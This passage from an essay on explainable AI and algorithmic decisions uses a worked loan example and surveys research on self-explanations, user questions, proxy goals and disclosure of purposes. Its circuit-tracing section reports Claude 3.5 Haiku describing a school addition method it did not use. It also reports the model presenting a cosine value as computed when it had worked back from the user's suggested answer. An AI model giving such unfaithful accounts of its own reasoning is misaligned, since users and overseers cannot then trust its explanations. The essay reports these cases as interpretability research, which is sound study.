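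Human readers benefit too. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people questions that GPT-4 had answered and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions. Their predictions improved when they could read GPT-4's explanation, though how much they improved depended on how the researchers altered the question. In a larger comparison with language models as the readers, explanations written after the answer helped about as much as chains of thought written before it. The study used general knowledge questions rather than credit files, so explanations might help a credit applicant more or less than they helped these readers.

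An applicant can also ask the model for a counterfactual and check it by submitting the altered application. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that larger models more often propose changes that reverse their own decisions. Prompting the models with rationales made the proposed changes smaller and closer to what people would pick, but less likely to reverse the decision, so an operator that judged these explanations by how sensible they looked would choose the less reliable ones.

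### Tracing the computation

All of these tests treat the model as a black box. A white-box test instead traces how the network computes a particular answer and compares that with the model's own explanation. This is hard mainly because a single unit in the network usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so its activity has no clear meaning.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic was selling to customers at the time. Their method, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* sets out, involves these steps:

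1. Train a replacement for parts of the network, made of features that are mostly inactive on any one text. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. The replacement for Haiku had 30 million of them.
2. Run a prompt and record which features are active and how strongly each one pushes others up or down.
3. Remove the features that contribute little to the answer and group the rest by meaning. The result is a diagram of the route from prompt to answer.
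4. Suppress or swap some of the features in the original model, and see whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

The last step is essential because the diagram describes the replacement model, not the original. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the diagram showed steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model output "Sacramento".

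Lindsey and colleagues' clearest case of a wrong self-explanation is a sum. Haiku correctly answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. Inside the network, one route estimated that the total was near 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it must end in 5. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method and it gives the right result, so no reader could have spotted the discrepancy from the text. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to add by whatever route reduced its errors, but learned to describe addition from descriptions that people had written.

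In another case, a user asked for help with a calculation that included multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and mentioned having got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the diagram showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's suggested result, the model's supposed calculation changed to match. Planting a hint would show that the suggestion affected the model's output, and tracing also showed how the model used it.

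Such tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those diagrams captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The replacement leaves errors that nobody can interpret. The method also doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on, so in the cosine example it couldn't show why the model used the user's result at all. People had to name and group the features by hand. Later methods try to automate the comparison between a model's written reasoning and its internal computation. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), for example, traces circuits for selected sentences of the reasoning. A lender still couldn't give a refused applicant a complete white-box explanation of this kind.

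*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) uses simpler internal measurements to study hiring. It identifies a direction in a model's internal numbers that corresponds to expertise. Pushing the numbers along this direction changes how often the model hires. The internal signals that affected hiring differed between demographic groups even where the hiring decisions did not directly show it, so testing only a model's behaviour can underestimate these internal differences.

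*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) examines where such differences come from. The models it tested favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. Alignment, the later training that developers use to make a model behave as they intend, had shifted the models' internal representation of disability towards lower odds of hiring, and those of gender and race towards higher odds. In Olmo-3, whose training data are public, the alignment data mentioned disability least of the three. These findings begin to answer Selbst and Barocas's question of why a model's rules are what they are. A rejected candidate who asked the model for its reasons would be unlikely to learn any of this.

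### Attributions turned into prose

A language model can also write up an explanation produced by another method. Suppose the lender goes back to its formula and has a language model write a letter based on the refused applicant's attributions, which were largest for income and next largest for the debt ratio. The language model had no part in the decision, so it doesn't matter whether it can explain its own decisions. The letter needs two separate checks, one for whether the attributions accurately describe the credit model and one for whether the letter accurately describes the attributions.

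The second check is fairly easy. "Compared with our average applicant, your income lowered your score most, followed by your debt ratio" matches the calculated values. "Your income is unstable" would be unsupported, because the formula doesn't include stability. "An average income would have secured the loan" would be false, because the score would still have been too low. A language model might add either of these sentences because refusal letters often contain similar claims. The lender could have a program compare every factor, direction and ranking in the letter with the calculated values before sending it.

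A letter that reports the attributions correctly still has all their weaknesses. If another random sample would have ranked the debt ratio first, good prose only makes an accidental ranking more convincing. Prose can, however, express a condition, such as "your debt counted against you only because your income was below 50,000 euros", while a list of attributions gives each input a single number. Mayne and colleagues mention this advantage when they compare self-explanations with LIME and SHAP. But the language model can't work out such a condition from the attributions, so the lender would have to establish it by testing the credit model and then supply it for the letter.

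## What do people want to know about an algorithmic decision?

A letter can report a credit model's attributions correctly without answering the applicant's question. The applicant may want to know whether the lender had the right income figure, or why it uses a model for such decisions at all.

The computer scientists Brian Lim and Anind Dey collected questions from members of the public about context-aware applications, which adapt to the user's situation. Their main types fit a loan decision well:

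- What: "What did the system decide?"
- Why: "Why did it refuse the loan?"
- Why not: "Why didn't it approve the loan?"
- What if: "What would it decide if I earned 50,000 euros?"
- How to: "How can I get it to approve the loan?"

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles, lists almost the same types of question, with "how" and "what else" added. All of them are about what the system does, not what the lender wants from it.

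### Why this and not that?

People often ask "why" and "why not" at once. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) reviews more than 250 social science publications on explanation. One of its main findings is that people ask why P happened instead of some Q, which Miller calls the foil. According to *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), people sometimes leave the foil unspoken, so whoever answers has to guess it.

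The answer depends on which foil is guessed. Suppose the lender's refused applicant, who scored 1.2 when the cut-off was 2.2, asks "Why did you refuse me?" If the foil is approval, the answer is that the score was 1.0 too low, along with what would have made up the difference. But the applicant may be thinking of a colleague who earns the same 40,000 euros and got a loan with a score of 2.6, a debt ratio of 10 per cent and eight years at one address. Debt then accounts for 0.8 of the 1.4 difference between their scores and time at the address for 0.6, while income explains none of it. The foil may also be the applicant's own successful application last year, with identical entries, in which case the lender must have changed its formula or its cut-off. A SHAP chart compares the applicant with the average applicant, a foil few people have in mind when they ask.

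Miller also finds that people expect one or two causes, not the complete set, and that they choose them with some bias. Statistics alone rarely satisfy them. An applicant who is told "applicants like you default more often" still wonders why. A good explanation also depends on what the listener already believes, as in conversation. Most of this research studied people explaining things to each other. Miller expects the findings to carry over to machines, partly because people attribute human-like traits to them.

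### Question banks

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, drew up a list of questions for designers of AI products by working out which questions each existing explanation method could answer. The list has nine categories. Three cover the training data, the output and the model's performance, and a fourth covers how the model works overall. The other five are why, why not, what if, "how to be that" (what would have to change for a different prediction) and "how to still be this" (what could change without affecting the prediction).

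They then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM about what the users of their products ask. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. Many of the rest made sense only for one product, but others were more general, such as how the system would change over time, what a term meant, and what other people's experience of the system had been.

People usually asked why the system had made a particular prediction because a result had surprised them. These questions came up for every product and often ranked at the top. Questions about model performance repeatedly ranked last, especially for users without a background in AI. Practitioners doubted that an accuracy figure would tell such users whether the system was good enough for their purpose. Counterfactual questions didn't rank high either, and only three of the users' questions were of this kind.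 This seems to be weak evidence against counterfactual explanations, because few commercial products offered them at the time, and people seldom ask for something they have never seen. Most of these users were also professionals working with predictions about things such as late deliveries, not people whom a system had just turned down.

Available tools handled "why not" questions worst. In a tool for managing sales stock that one practitioner worked on, LIME could attribute a poor forecast for a pair of trousers to their boot cut, but it couldn't tell the user whether a skinny cut would have sold. Another practitioner, who worked on supply chains, pointed out that the reason for a predicted delay determines what to do next, since a quick phone call may fix a smaller problem but nobody can change the weather.

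Liao and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the question bank: all the practitioners worked for one company, and they were reporting other people's questions. Starting from existing methods also tilts the list towards questions that researchers already knew how to answer. For *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) collected questions directly from users. Nine doctors and research nurses supplied 54 questions about a planned system for predicting which patients were at risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay. One wanted to know what had been done for patients with the same risk profile who did well. A feature attribution cannot answer that, because the information is in the hospital's treatment records.

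For software in general, the workings of an algorithm are a minor concern. Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, asked 84 people about the three programs they had used most recently. They avoided asking directly whether people wanted explanations, because earlier studies had found that this encourages a yes. Instead they asked what had confused or frustrated people, and identified 315 needs for explanation in the answers:

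| What people needed explained | Share of needs |
|---|---|
| Interaction, such as how to set up an e-mail filter | 50.5% |
| System behaviour | 30.2% |
| – of which an algorithm or its output | 4.8% |
| Domain knowledge, such as unfamiliar terms | 8.6% |
| Privacy and security | 7.3% |
| User interface | 3.5% |

Most of these programs were messaging, e-mail, office software and the like, which seldom decide anything important about their users, so the 4.8 per cent figure is weak evidence about loans. Demand looks much higher when researchers ask people directly. *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025) found that people generally wanted explanations for all 14 systems it presented, whether or not they used AI.

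### A vote on two systems

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied people much closer to the position of a decision subject. They interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI, 12 about each of two systems.

One system was a private company's algorithm for the Austrian public employment agency. Like the lender's formula, it used logistic regression, here to predict a job-seeker's chances of finding work from data such as age, education and nationality. Counsellors were to use the scores to choose support measures, but the project stopped in 2021 over privacy objections, before the algorithm went live. Six counsellors and six current or former job-seekers discussed the algorithm.

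The other system was a wristband that raises an alarm when an older person falls. It also records movement, sleep and eating behaviour so a care organisation can monitor the wearer remotely. Most of the people who discussed it were retired, and the group included two care workers and a doctor.

The researchers presented the task as a small citizens' referendum on whether to adopt the system. Participants could ask anything for 15 minutes, and a researcher answered from prepared information. In a second 15-minute round, they also had a shortened version of Liao and colleagues' question bank. Then they wrote "yes" or "no" on a ballot. They rated the system's risks and benefits, and their own understanding and confidence, at the start and again after voting.

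Their questions became a question bank for novices, with four categories:

| Category | Questions asked | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System context | 69 | What is the intention behind it? Who is responsible for it? Is it right to use it? |
| System usage | 89 | How do people operate it? How will it affect relations between people? What does it cost? |
| Data | 43 | Where do the data come from? Are they correct, representative and safe? |
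| System specifications | 187 | Which features does it consider, and why? What mistakes is it likely to make? |

The totals overstate people's spontaneous interest in technical matters. Participants asked most of the questions about data, and many about specifications, only after seeing the practitioners' question bank, and some of these questions repeated it word for word. Participants asked about errors, limitations and the features behind a score without prompting. The main additions to the practitioners' bank were questions about context and usage, which it had barely covered.

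The wristband and the employment algorithm prompted different questions. The wristband drew 30 of the 31 questions about practical operation, such as whether the wearer could shower with it. The employment algorithm drew 28 of the 31 questions about input features and most of the 18 about the intention behind a system. Schmude and colleagues conclude that people who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind deployment, while those who saw low risks asked how the system operates.

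This pattern is plausible, but it rests largely on a comparison between two systems that differ in more than risk. People have to charge and wear a wristband, so they will ask about that however risky they think the wristband is. Participants were also critical of the employment agency, and distrust of an institution may be enough to make people ask about its motives. The votes reflected the difference, with 11 of the 12 participants voting for the wristband, while five voted for the employment algorithm, six voted against it and one declined to vote.

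The sample was small and came from one region, and the retired participants were mostly from an apartment complex known for its good quality of living. Participants were also asking as voters, who have an obvious reason to ask what a system is for, whereas someone the system has just refused may care more about getting a different answer next time. People didn't always know what to ask. Several felt that something was missing but couldn't say what, and one asked how the researcher would vote. The answers made nine people more confident in their decision, but only four felt they understood the system better, and six felt they understood it less.

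### The alarm clock

Two people can use nearly the same words and want different answers. To sort the questions by what people were after, Schmude and colleagues used three "stances" that go back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose someone asks why an alarm clock is buzzing:

- From the mechanical stance, it buzzes because a circuit has connected the power source to the buzzer.
- From the design stance, it is doing what an alarm clock is for, which is to wake its owner at the set time.
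- From the intentional stance, it buzzes because its owner wanted enough time before leaving for work.

All three answers are true. For the refused loan, the mechanical answer is that the applicant's entries add up to a score below the cut-off. The design answer is that the formula and the cut-off are meant to pick out people who are very likely to repay. The intentional answer might be that the lender would rather lose some good customers than take on more bad loans. SHAP, LIME and counterfactual searches help mainly with the mechanical answer.

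In Dennett's account, someone who takes the intentional stance predicts an agent's actions from the beliefs it ought to have. Schmude and colleagues mostly apply this stance to the institution behind the system, which avoids attributing desires to a formula. They found that people often took the mechanical stance when asking about data and specifications, and the design stance when asking about usage. People took the intentional stance when asking about values, as one job-seeker did in asking about a right of appeal.

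Assigning a stance takes interpretation. One participant asked for the sample size of the training data, which a number would answer. Another assumed that the sample was "large enough", and responding to that would also require saying what it has to be large enough for.

### Later studies

The group's next study, *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita et al., 2025), examined what people need in order to challenge a decision. The researchers interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design. The experts considered an algorithm that the French welfare agency uses to detect fraud, partly from the viewpoint of a fictional recipient whom it had flagged. The study separates descriptive explainability, which covers how a system works, from normative explainability, which covers the reasons for its decisions and deployment, and who is in charge. The experts thought that people need normative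 information to contest a decision. One said that a description alone doesn't show that a decision is "correct, accurate, and legit". The experts' view supports the novices' interest in intentions, although they were imagining what a recipient would need.

Other recent studies find questions that explanations of a model don't cover. *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction* (2025) found that users of a tool that predicts the outcome of fertility treatment mainly questioned its design and features. One user complained that the tool didn't ask about an underlying condition. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025), people who watched driving scenarios with autonomous vehicles wanted to contest the vehicles' behaviour as well as understand it. Few if any existing tools could answer their questions.

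*Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) studied job applicants who had been interviewed by AI and found that some didn't even know who or what had reviewed their performance. One company had announced its AI interview only as a "standard interview procedure", without saying what the system would assess.

### Who could answer?

The right explanation also depends on why someone is asking. In *Invisible Users* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2023), 32 laypeople chose between forms of explanation for different goals. Those who wanted to improve their own result looked for features they could control. Those checking for bias wanted to know whether the system performed equally well for minorities. When participants agreed with the system, they sometimes needed no explanation.

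Liao and colleagues' 2021 study includes a guide that matches types of question to types of explanation, but it doesn't cover who has the information. For the lender, the matches might look like this:

| Who asks | Question | What would answer it | Who holds the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Why did you refuse me instead of approving the loan? | A counterfactual explanation | The lender, or anyone who can test altered applications |
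| Refused applicant | Did you have the right facts about me? | A copy of the entries used | The lender has the entries; the applicant knows the facts |
| Refused applicant | Why do you use this system, and what is it for? | An objective explanation | The lender's management |
| Loan officer | What counted most against this applicant? | Feature attributions, with the baseline stated | The team that runs the model |
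| Loan officer | When should I overrule the score? | Known limitations and error rates for similar cases | The developers |
| Regulator | What rule do you apply to everyone? | A white-box explanation, or a surrogate model with its fidelity | The lender, or the vendor of a bought-in model |
| Regulator | Does the model make more mistakes about some groups? | Error rates for each group | The lender, if it records who belongs to which group |
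| Developer | Why did the model get this case wrong? | Attributions and tests with altered inputs | The developer, once the lender knows whether the borrower repaid |
| Developer | Will it work for next year's applicants? | A description of the training data and results on recent loans | The lender and its data suppliers |

The applicant has almost none of this. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes giving people the means to test a system's decisions, through licensed representatives in high-risk areas. For example, a tester who sees a score of 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80 can find out exactly which changes would have been enough. Testing would answer "why not", "what if" and "how to" questions, but it wouldn't reveal what the lender is trying to achieve or who chose the threshold.

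People refused a loan may want to know whether the refusal was a mistake, but nobody has the information to tell them. A lender finds out whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but it never learns whether those it refused would have done so. It can only estimate how many of its refusals were mistakes.

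## Why do a system's goals leave those questions unanswered?

Whether a refusal was a mistake also depends on the lender's goal. A lender that earns little on each good loan may be willing to refuse many applicants who would have repaid. The intention gap is the mismatch between the applicant, who needs the money and wants to know why they can't have it, and the lender, who built its model to make a profit. Nothing in the model concerns what the money would do for the applicant.

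Orphanou and colleagues write that "why" explanations fill "the gap between the user's needs and the system's goals". They don't define the gap in that passage or cite evidence that an explanation can fill it. The sentence comes shortly after a mention of Friedrich and Zanker, so readers might attribute the idea to them, but the abstract of their 2011 taxonomy mentions other aims for explanations, namely trust, confidence in decisions and utility.

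### Earlier versions of the idea

The phrase "intention gap" already had a different meaning in image search. *Recent Advance in Content-based Image Retrieval* (2017) uses it for the difference between the picture someone wants and the example image or sketch they submit as a query. The search engine is designed to find what the user wants, so a better query, such as one that marks the region of interest, narrows the gap. A loan applicant can't narrow the gap this way, because the lender already knows what the applicant wants.

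*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, finds that both early expert systems and their successors generally ignored users' goals, and that the goals of users, systems and explanations "remained ill-specified". Schmude and colleagues describe a related mismatch between what a system can technically do and what people need from it socially, which can lead people to distrust the institution and reject the system. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) covers the operator's side. A provider that explains its advice to win users' trust may want that trust mainly because it keeps people using the system.

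The gap arises partly because such projects begin with the decision-makers' requests. According to *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (2024), analysts start by working out the problem with the decision-makers they are to assist. For the lender, that means the credit department. Applicants take no part in this, and even the credit department may describe its own needs incompletely. An efficient tool then amplifies the priorities set at the start.

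### From an aim to a decision

A computer can't fit a model to an aim such as "lend profitably". The lender has to turn the aim into something measurable, and each step leaves something out:

| Stage | The lender's choice | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make a profit on loans | What a loan would do for the applicant |
| Proxy | Whether past borrowers repaid in full within three years | Why some didn't, and what repaying cost the others |
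| Objective function | The total error of the predicted probabilities on past loans | Which errors are expensive, and for whom |
| Cut-off | Approve at 90 per cent or above | How close the applicant came, and what a refusal costs them |

Under this proxy, a borrower who falls ill and pays off the loan a month late counts as a default, just like one who never meant to pay. A borrower who repays on time by selling the car they need for work counts as a success.

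The objective function loses something less obvious. Logistic regression normally chooses the weights that minimise

−Σ [ y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p) ]

where p is the predicted probability of repayment, and y is 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who defaulted. Giving a 20 per cent chance to someone who repaid adds 1.61 to the total, and so does giving an 80 per cent chance to someone who defaulted. The function treats these errors as equally bad, although one would lose the lender a little interest and the other most of a loan. The difference enters the decision only at the cut-off.

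*When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026) describes a similar chain in systems that optimise for human preferences. People express an intention, and developers put it into machine-readable form, build a proxy from it and combine that proxy with other objectives. Context, differences between individuals and the relationships between objectives can be lost along the way. The paper calls the result the "Human-Proxy Gap" and distinguishes it from prediction error, because a model can accurately predict a target that doesn't reflect what the user needs. A more accurate model would help the lender predict who will repay within three years, but the applicant's reasons for borrowing would still not affect the decision.

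Some systems have no explicit target of this kind. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) borrow a distinction between systems that automate existing rules, systems that learn to imitate past decisions and systems that derive their rules from a chosen target. People's purposes shape all three. Welfare software carries out rules that officials wrote. A model that learns from past decisions inherits the aims of the people who made them, as with the admissions model built from two researchers' judgements.

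### The lender's cut-off

The lender earns 500 euros on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 4,500 euros when a borrower defaults. Its expected profit on a loan is therefore

500p − 4,500(1 − p) = 5,000p − 4,500

The lender breaks even when p, the chance of repayment, is 4,500/5,000, or 90 per cent. The refused applicant has a 77 per cent chance of repaying. Of 100 such applicants, 77 would repay and bring in 38,500 euros, while 23 would default and cost 103,500. The lender would lose an average of 650 euros per loan, so it refuses all 100, including the 77 who would have repaid.

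Suppose a public lender uses the same formula. It also loses 4,500 euros on a default, but it values each repaid loan at 1,500 euros, because it counts 1,000 euros of benefit to the borrower and the local economy on top of the interest. It breaks even when 75 per cent of loans are repaid (4,500/6,000). The same 100 applicants would bring benefits worth 115,500 euros against losses of 103,500, so it approves them.

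If G is the value of a repaid loan and L the loss on a default, the break-even probability is L / (G + L). At that point the odds of repayment are L to G, so the cut-off on the lender's log-odds score is

cut-off = ln(L / G)

The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, and that of 3 is about 1.1. The applicant's score of 1.2 lies between the two cut-offs:

| | Private lender | Public lender |
|---|---|---|
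| Value of a repaid loan | 500 euros | 1,500 euros |
| Loss on a default | 4,500 euros | 4,500 euros |
| Break-even probability | 90% | 75% |
| Cut-off score | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Applicant's score | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Attributions (income, debt ratio, years at address) | −0.5, −0.4, −0.3 | −0.5, −0.4, −0.3 |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve |

The model, the applicant and every attribution are the same, so a SHAP chart can't show why one lender refused and the other approved. A counterfactual depends on the cut-off. From the private lender's, the applicant would learn that they needed another 20,000 euros of income, while from the public lender's they could learn that they would still have got the loan with about 2,000 euros less. Someone who saw both could work out that the public lender is less strict, but not that it puts a value on what the loan does for the borrower. A white-box explanation that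 shows the cut-off at 2.2 has the same limitation.

Income and debt also decided the case, since a richer applicant would have got the loan from either lender. But the answer to any "why" question depends on the comparison. When we compare how two lenders with different goals treat the same applicant, the whole difference comes from a figure that is not a feature of the applicant.

### Health costs in place of health

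Many American health systems use software to find patients with complex needs, who then receive extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used product, using records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The programme was meant to help the patients who needed it most, and the developers used the predicted cost of each patient's care in the following year as a proxy for need. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically.

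The software didn't use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for black and white patients. But black patients cost about 1,800 dollars a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. At the score needed for automatic entry, black patients therefore had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Removing this disparity would have raised the share of black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

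This is close to a pure case of the intention gap, since the model did well at what it was trained to do. An attribution for a patient who just missed the threshold might have accurately listed few hospital stays and low spending on drugs, without showing that the problem was what the score predicted. The researchers trained new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost and health, which reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent.

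Cost is a plausible proxy for illness because sick people cost more to treat and hospitals already record the figures. An insurer also needs exactly this prediction to forecast its spending. The problem arose when hospitals used the spending forecast to decide who needed care. Similarly, the pneumonia model that suited insurers would have been dangerous for deciding whom to admit.

### Engagement in place of what people want

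Social media feeds turn an aim into a ranking rule instead of a cut-off. A typical system predicts how likely the user is to take various actions on each post, multiplies each probability by a weight and sorts the posts by the total:

score = Σ weight of action × probability of action

In the weights that Twitter published in April 2023, a like counted 0.5 and a reply 13.5. Suppose a friend's holiday photo has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, and an infuriating political post has a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 5 per cent chance of a reply. On these two actions alone, the photo scores 0.185 and the political post 0.685, so the political post ranks higher. Users could learn from the weights that a reply counted as much as 27 likes, but not what the company hoped to gain from replies. The formula also counts a reply the same whether the user replied with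 pleasure or replied in anger and wishes they hadn't seen the post.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested how far such a ranking departs from what users say they want. In February 2023, the researchers collected posts from the Twitter feeds of 806 people. For each person, they took the ten posts the algorithm ranked highest and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed, then asked the person about each post.

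Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent in the chronological feed. The users said that the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer them to the chronological ones. Across all posts, they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection. Engagement is therefore a moderately good proxy for users' preferences on average, but it fails for political posts.

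The researchers also re-sorted the posts by the users' answers. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may have shown people more posts from their own side. Stated preferences are also a proxy, since they reflect what people endorse when asked and can miss what they would benefit from seeing.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested a different ranking without the platform's cooperation. During the 2024 American election campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds on X (formerly Twitter). Over ten days, showing people less or more partisan hostility changed their feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The effect is small, but it came from the ranking rule, which the operator chooses.

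### A gap in knowledge and a gap in purpose

Research on decision support has a better-known model of gaps, which Kayande and co-authors published in 2009. Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, apply it to AI. The model compares the algorithm's representation of the world, the user's understanding of the world and the world itself. Any two of these can differ:

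- The user may not follow the algorithm's logic, and so reject good advice or miss its mistakes.
- The algorithm may represent reality badly, for example because its data are biased.
- The user may be wrong about reality, as experts with fixed habits sometimes are.

All of these gaps concern knowledge, and explanations can help close them. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe how data scientists and domain experts do this by repeatedly explaining the model and the work to each other.

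Suppose the lender closed all three gaps. The applicant can read the formula, the formula gives true probabilities, and the applicant agrees that their chance of repaying is 77 per cent. The lender still refuses, because it needs a 90 per cent chance to break even. They want different things from the loan, even though neither is mistaken. The three-gap model fits a doctor and a diagnostic tool much better, since both are meant to find out what is wrong with the patient.

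The software in the health-cost case predicted costs well but represented patients' needs badly. Its poor representation of need could look like a failure of knowledge, but whether it was an error depends on whether one reads the score as a forecast of spending or a measure of need. The three-gap model takes the score's purpose as given.

### What an objective explanation must contain

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, give the most detailed account of how an operator could explain a system's purpose. They object that counterfactuals and other feature-based explanations assume the decision should depend on those features. A loan applicant learns which of their entries mattered, but not why the lender judges people by them. A proper account of the design would state the goal, how the developers translated it into mathematics, and how well the system achieves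 it. To explain individual decisions, the operator must also show that it applies the same rule to everyone.

For the lender, the contents might look like this:

| Element | What the lender would disclose | What a critic could then dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, and whom it benefits | It lends for profit and gives no weight to the applicant's benefit | Whether the applicant's benefit should count |
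| Translation | It predicts full repayment within three years and approves at 90 per cent, because a default costs nine times what a repaid loan earns | Whether three years is reasonable, and whether the 4,500 euros is right |
| Performance | How many approved borrowers repaid, how errors differ between groups, and which data it tested on | Whether the model works for people like the applicant |
| Consistency | It uses one formula and one cut-off, and announces any change | Whether an exception for someone else was fair |

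The translation deserves its own entry because one goal can be translated in several ways. Loi and colleagues give the example of an airline that wants to predict which customers it is losing. It could count customers as lost if they generate no revenue for a year, or only if they also take no flights in that time. Someone who flew all year on free promotional tickets is lost under the first definition but not the second.

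In their example, a football stadium checks faces against a database of terrorists. If the vendor trains the system to maximise the percentage of correct identifications, it treats letting a terrorist in as no worse than turning away an innocent fan. This technical choice contains a value judgement, as does the lender's ratio of nine to one. A security expert would probably reject the vendor's trade-off, but would first have to know that the vendor had made it.

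Stating the goal also means checking that a system's designers and the organisation that uses it have the same one. Loi and colleagues want these aims to match. The health software would have failed this test because its developers had it predict costs, while hospitals used it to find people in need. Such a mismatch is a particular danger when an organisation buys a model from an outside developer.

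In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Pamuk reaches a similar view from the standpoint of democratic control. Pamuk lists five things that a government might have to justify about an algorithm: the decision in one case, the rule behind it, the choice of what to optimise, how well the training achieved that goal, and the effects on society. Counterfactuals and disclosure of the model deal mainly with the individual decision and the rule, and leave out the choice of what to optimise, where the intention gap arises.

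Loi and colleagues go further and argue that if the goals are justifiable, the system achieves them to a justifiable degree and the operator applies it consistently, then every resulting decision is justified, even those based on wrong predictions. They compare this with fair institutions, which can produce outcomes that nobody would have chosen. The argument is a strong reply to an applicant who asks for a personal exception, because granting exceptions to everyone who asked would defeat the system's purpose. It is weaker when an applicant disputes the goal, because profit and public benefit are both respectable aims that can lead to opposite decisions about the same person, and the procedure could justify either decision.

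### Disclosing a goal and changing it

If the private lender published everything in the table, L/G would still be 9 and the cut-off 2.2. The applicant would know why the cut-off is so high but would still be below it. Explaining the lender's objective changes what the applicant believes but not the decision, which depends on what the lender values.

*Denied by an (unexplainable) algorithm* (Tomaino, Abdulhalim and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment in which stating a purpose changed how customers responded to a decision, without any change to the algorithm that made it. An online shopping platform used the algorithm to block purchases by customers who seemed to have too little money in their accounts. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them*, the sample contained 16,399 blocked purchases, averaging about 164 dollars. For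 every seventh one, the researchers added a sentence saying that the company blocks such purchases "to ensure the financial well-being of our customers". Those customers were 7.4 per cent less likely to complain to customer support, and support staff closed the resulting inquiries nearly two hours sooner.

The stated purpose may not have been the main one. The platform let its most trusted customers make purchases without enough money in their accounts, assuming they would soon top them up. This exception makes more sense if the platform mainly wanted to avoid unpaid purchases than if it wanted to protect customers from overspending, because trusted customers would have needed that protection too. The researchers acknowledge that their findings might offer less forthcoming firms "a transparency workaround". *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* also says in its abstract that an algorithm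 with a fair goal may still use an unfair mechanism, so even a true statement of purpose can't replace information about the model.

People can also understand a goal and reject it. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* describes how students in England learned that a simple algorithm had set their exam grades partly from their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. The students protested in cities around the country, and the government withdrew the grades within days. Knowing how the algorithm worked gave them something to object to, but changing the outcome took political pressure. Pamuk cites the point that transparency can be ineffective when citizens have no way to sanction officials. A refused borrower has less leverage than a national cohort of students, but can apply to another lender if there is one with a different goal.

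Disclosure is still useful. Because researchers knew that the health software predicted costs, they could show the harm and then help change the target. Kolářová and Schmude also value disclosed goals because people can hold an institution to them. If an organisation says that its algorithm is neutral about race and a decision looks racially biased, the person affected should be able to trigger a review. But Kolářová and Schmude don't want individuals to have to police a system, and they point to cookie banners, which give people a formal choice that many give up on. They want institutions to check the system's aims as well as its errors.

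Letting the people affected help set the goal is a more direct way to narrow the gap. Kolářová and Schmude describe a 2019 project in which people involved in a local food donation scheme helped design the algorithm that distributed the food. They could choose how much weight to give factors such as access to food, income and travel time. This made people more willing to accept decisions, even ones that sent a donation elsewhere. The lender could likewise give borrowers a say in how much a repaid loan should count. If the loss on a default stayed at 4,500 euros, the refused applicant would get the loan once the value of a repaid loan rose from 500 to about 1,360 euros.

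## Do "why" explanations narrow the gap or serve the operator?

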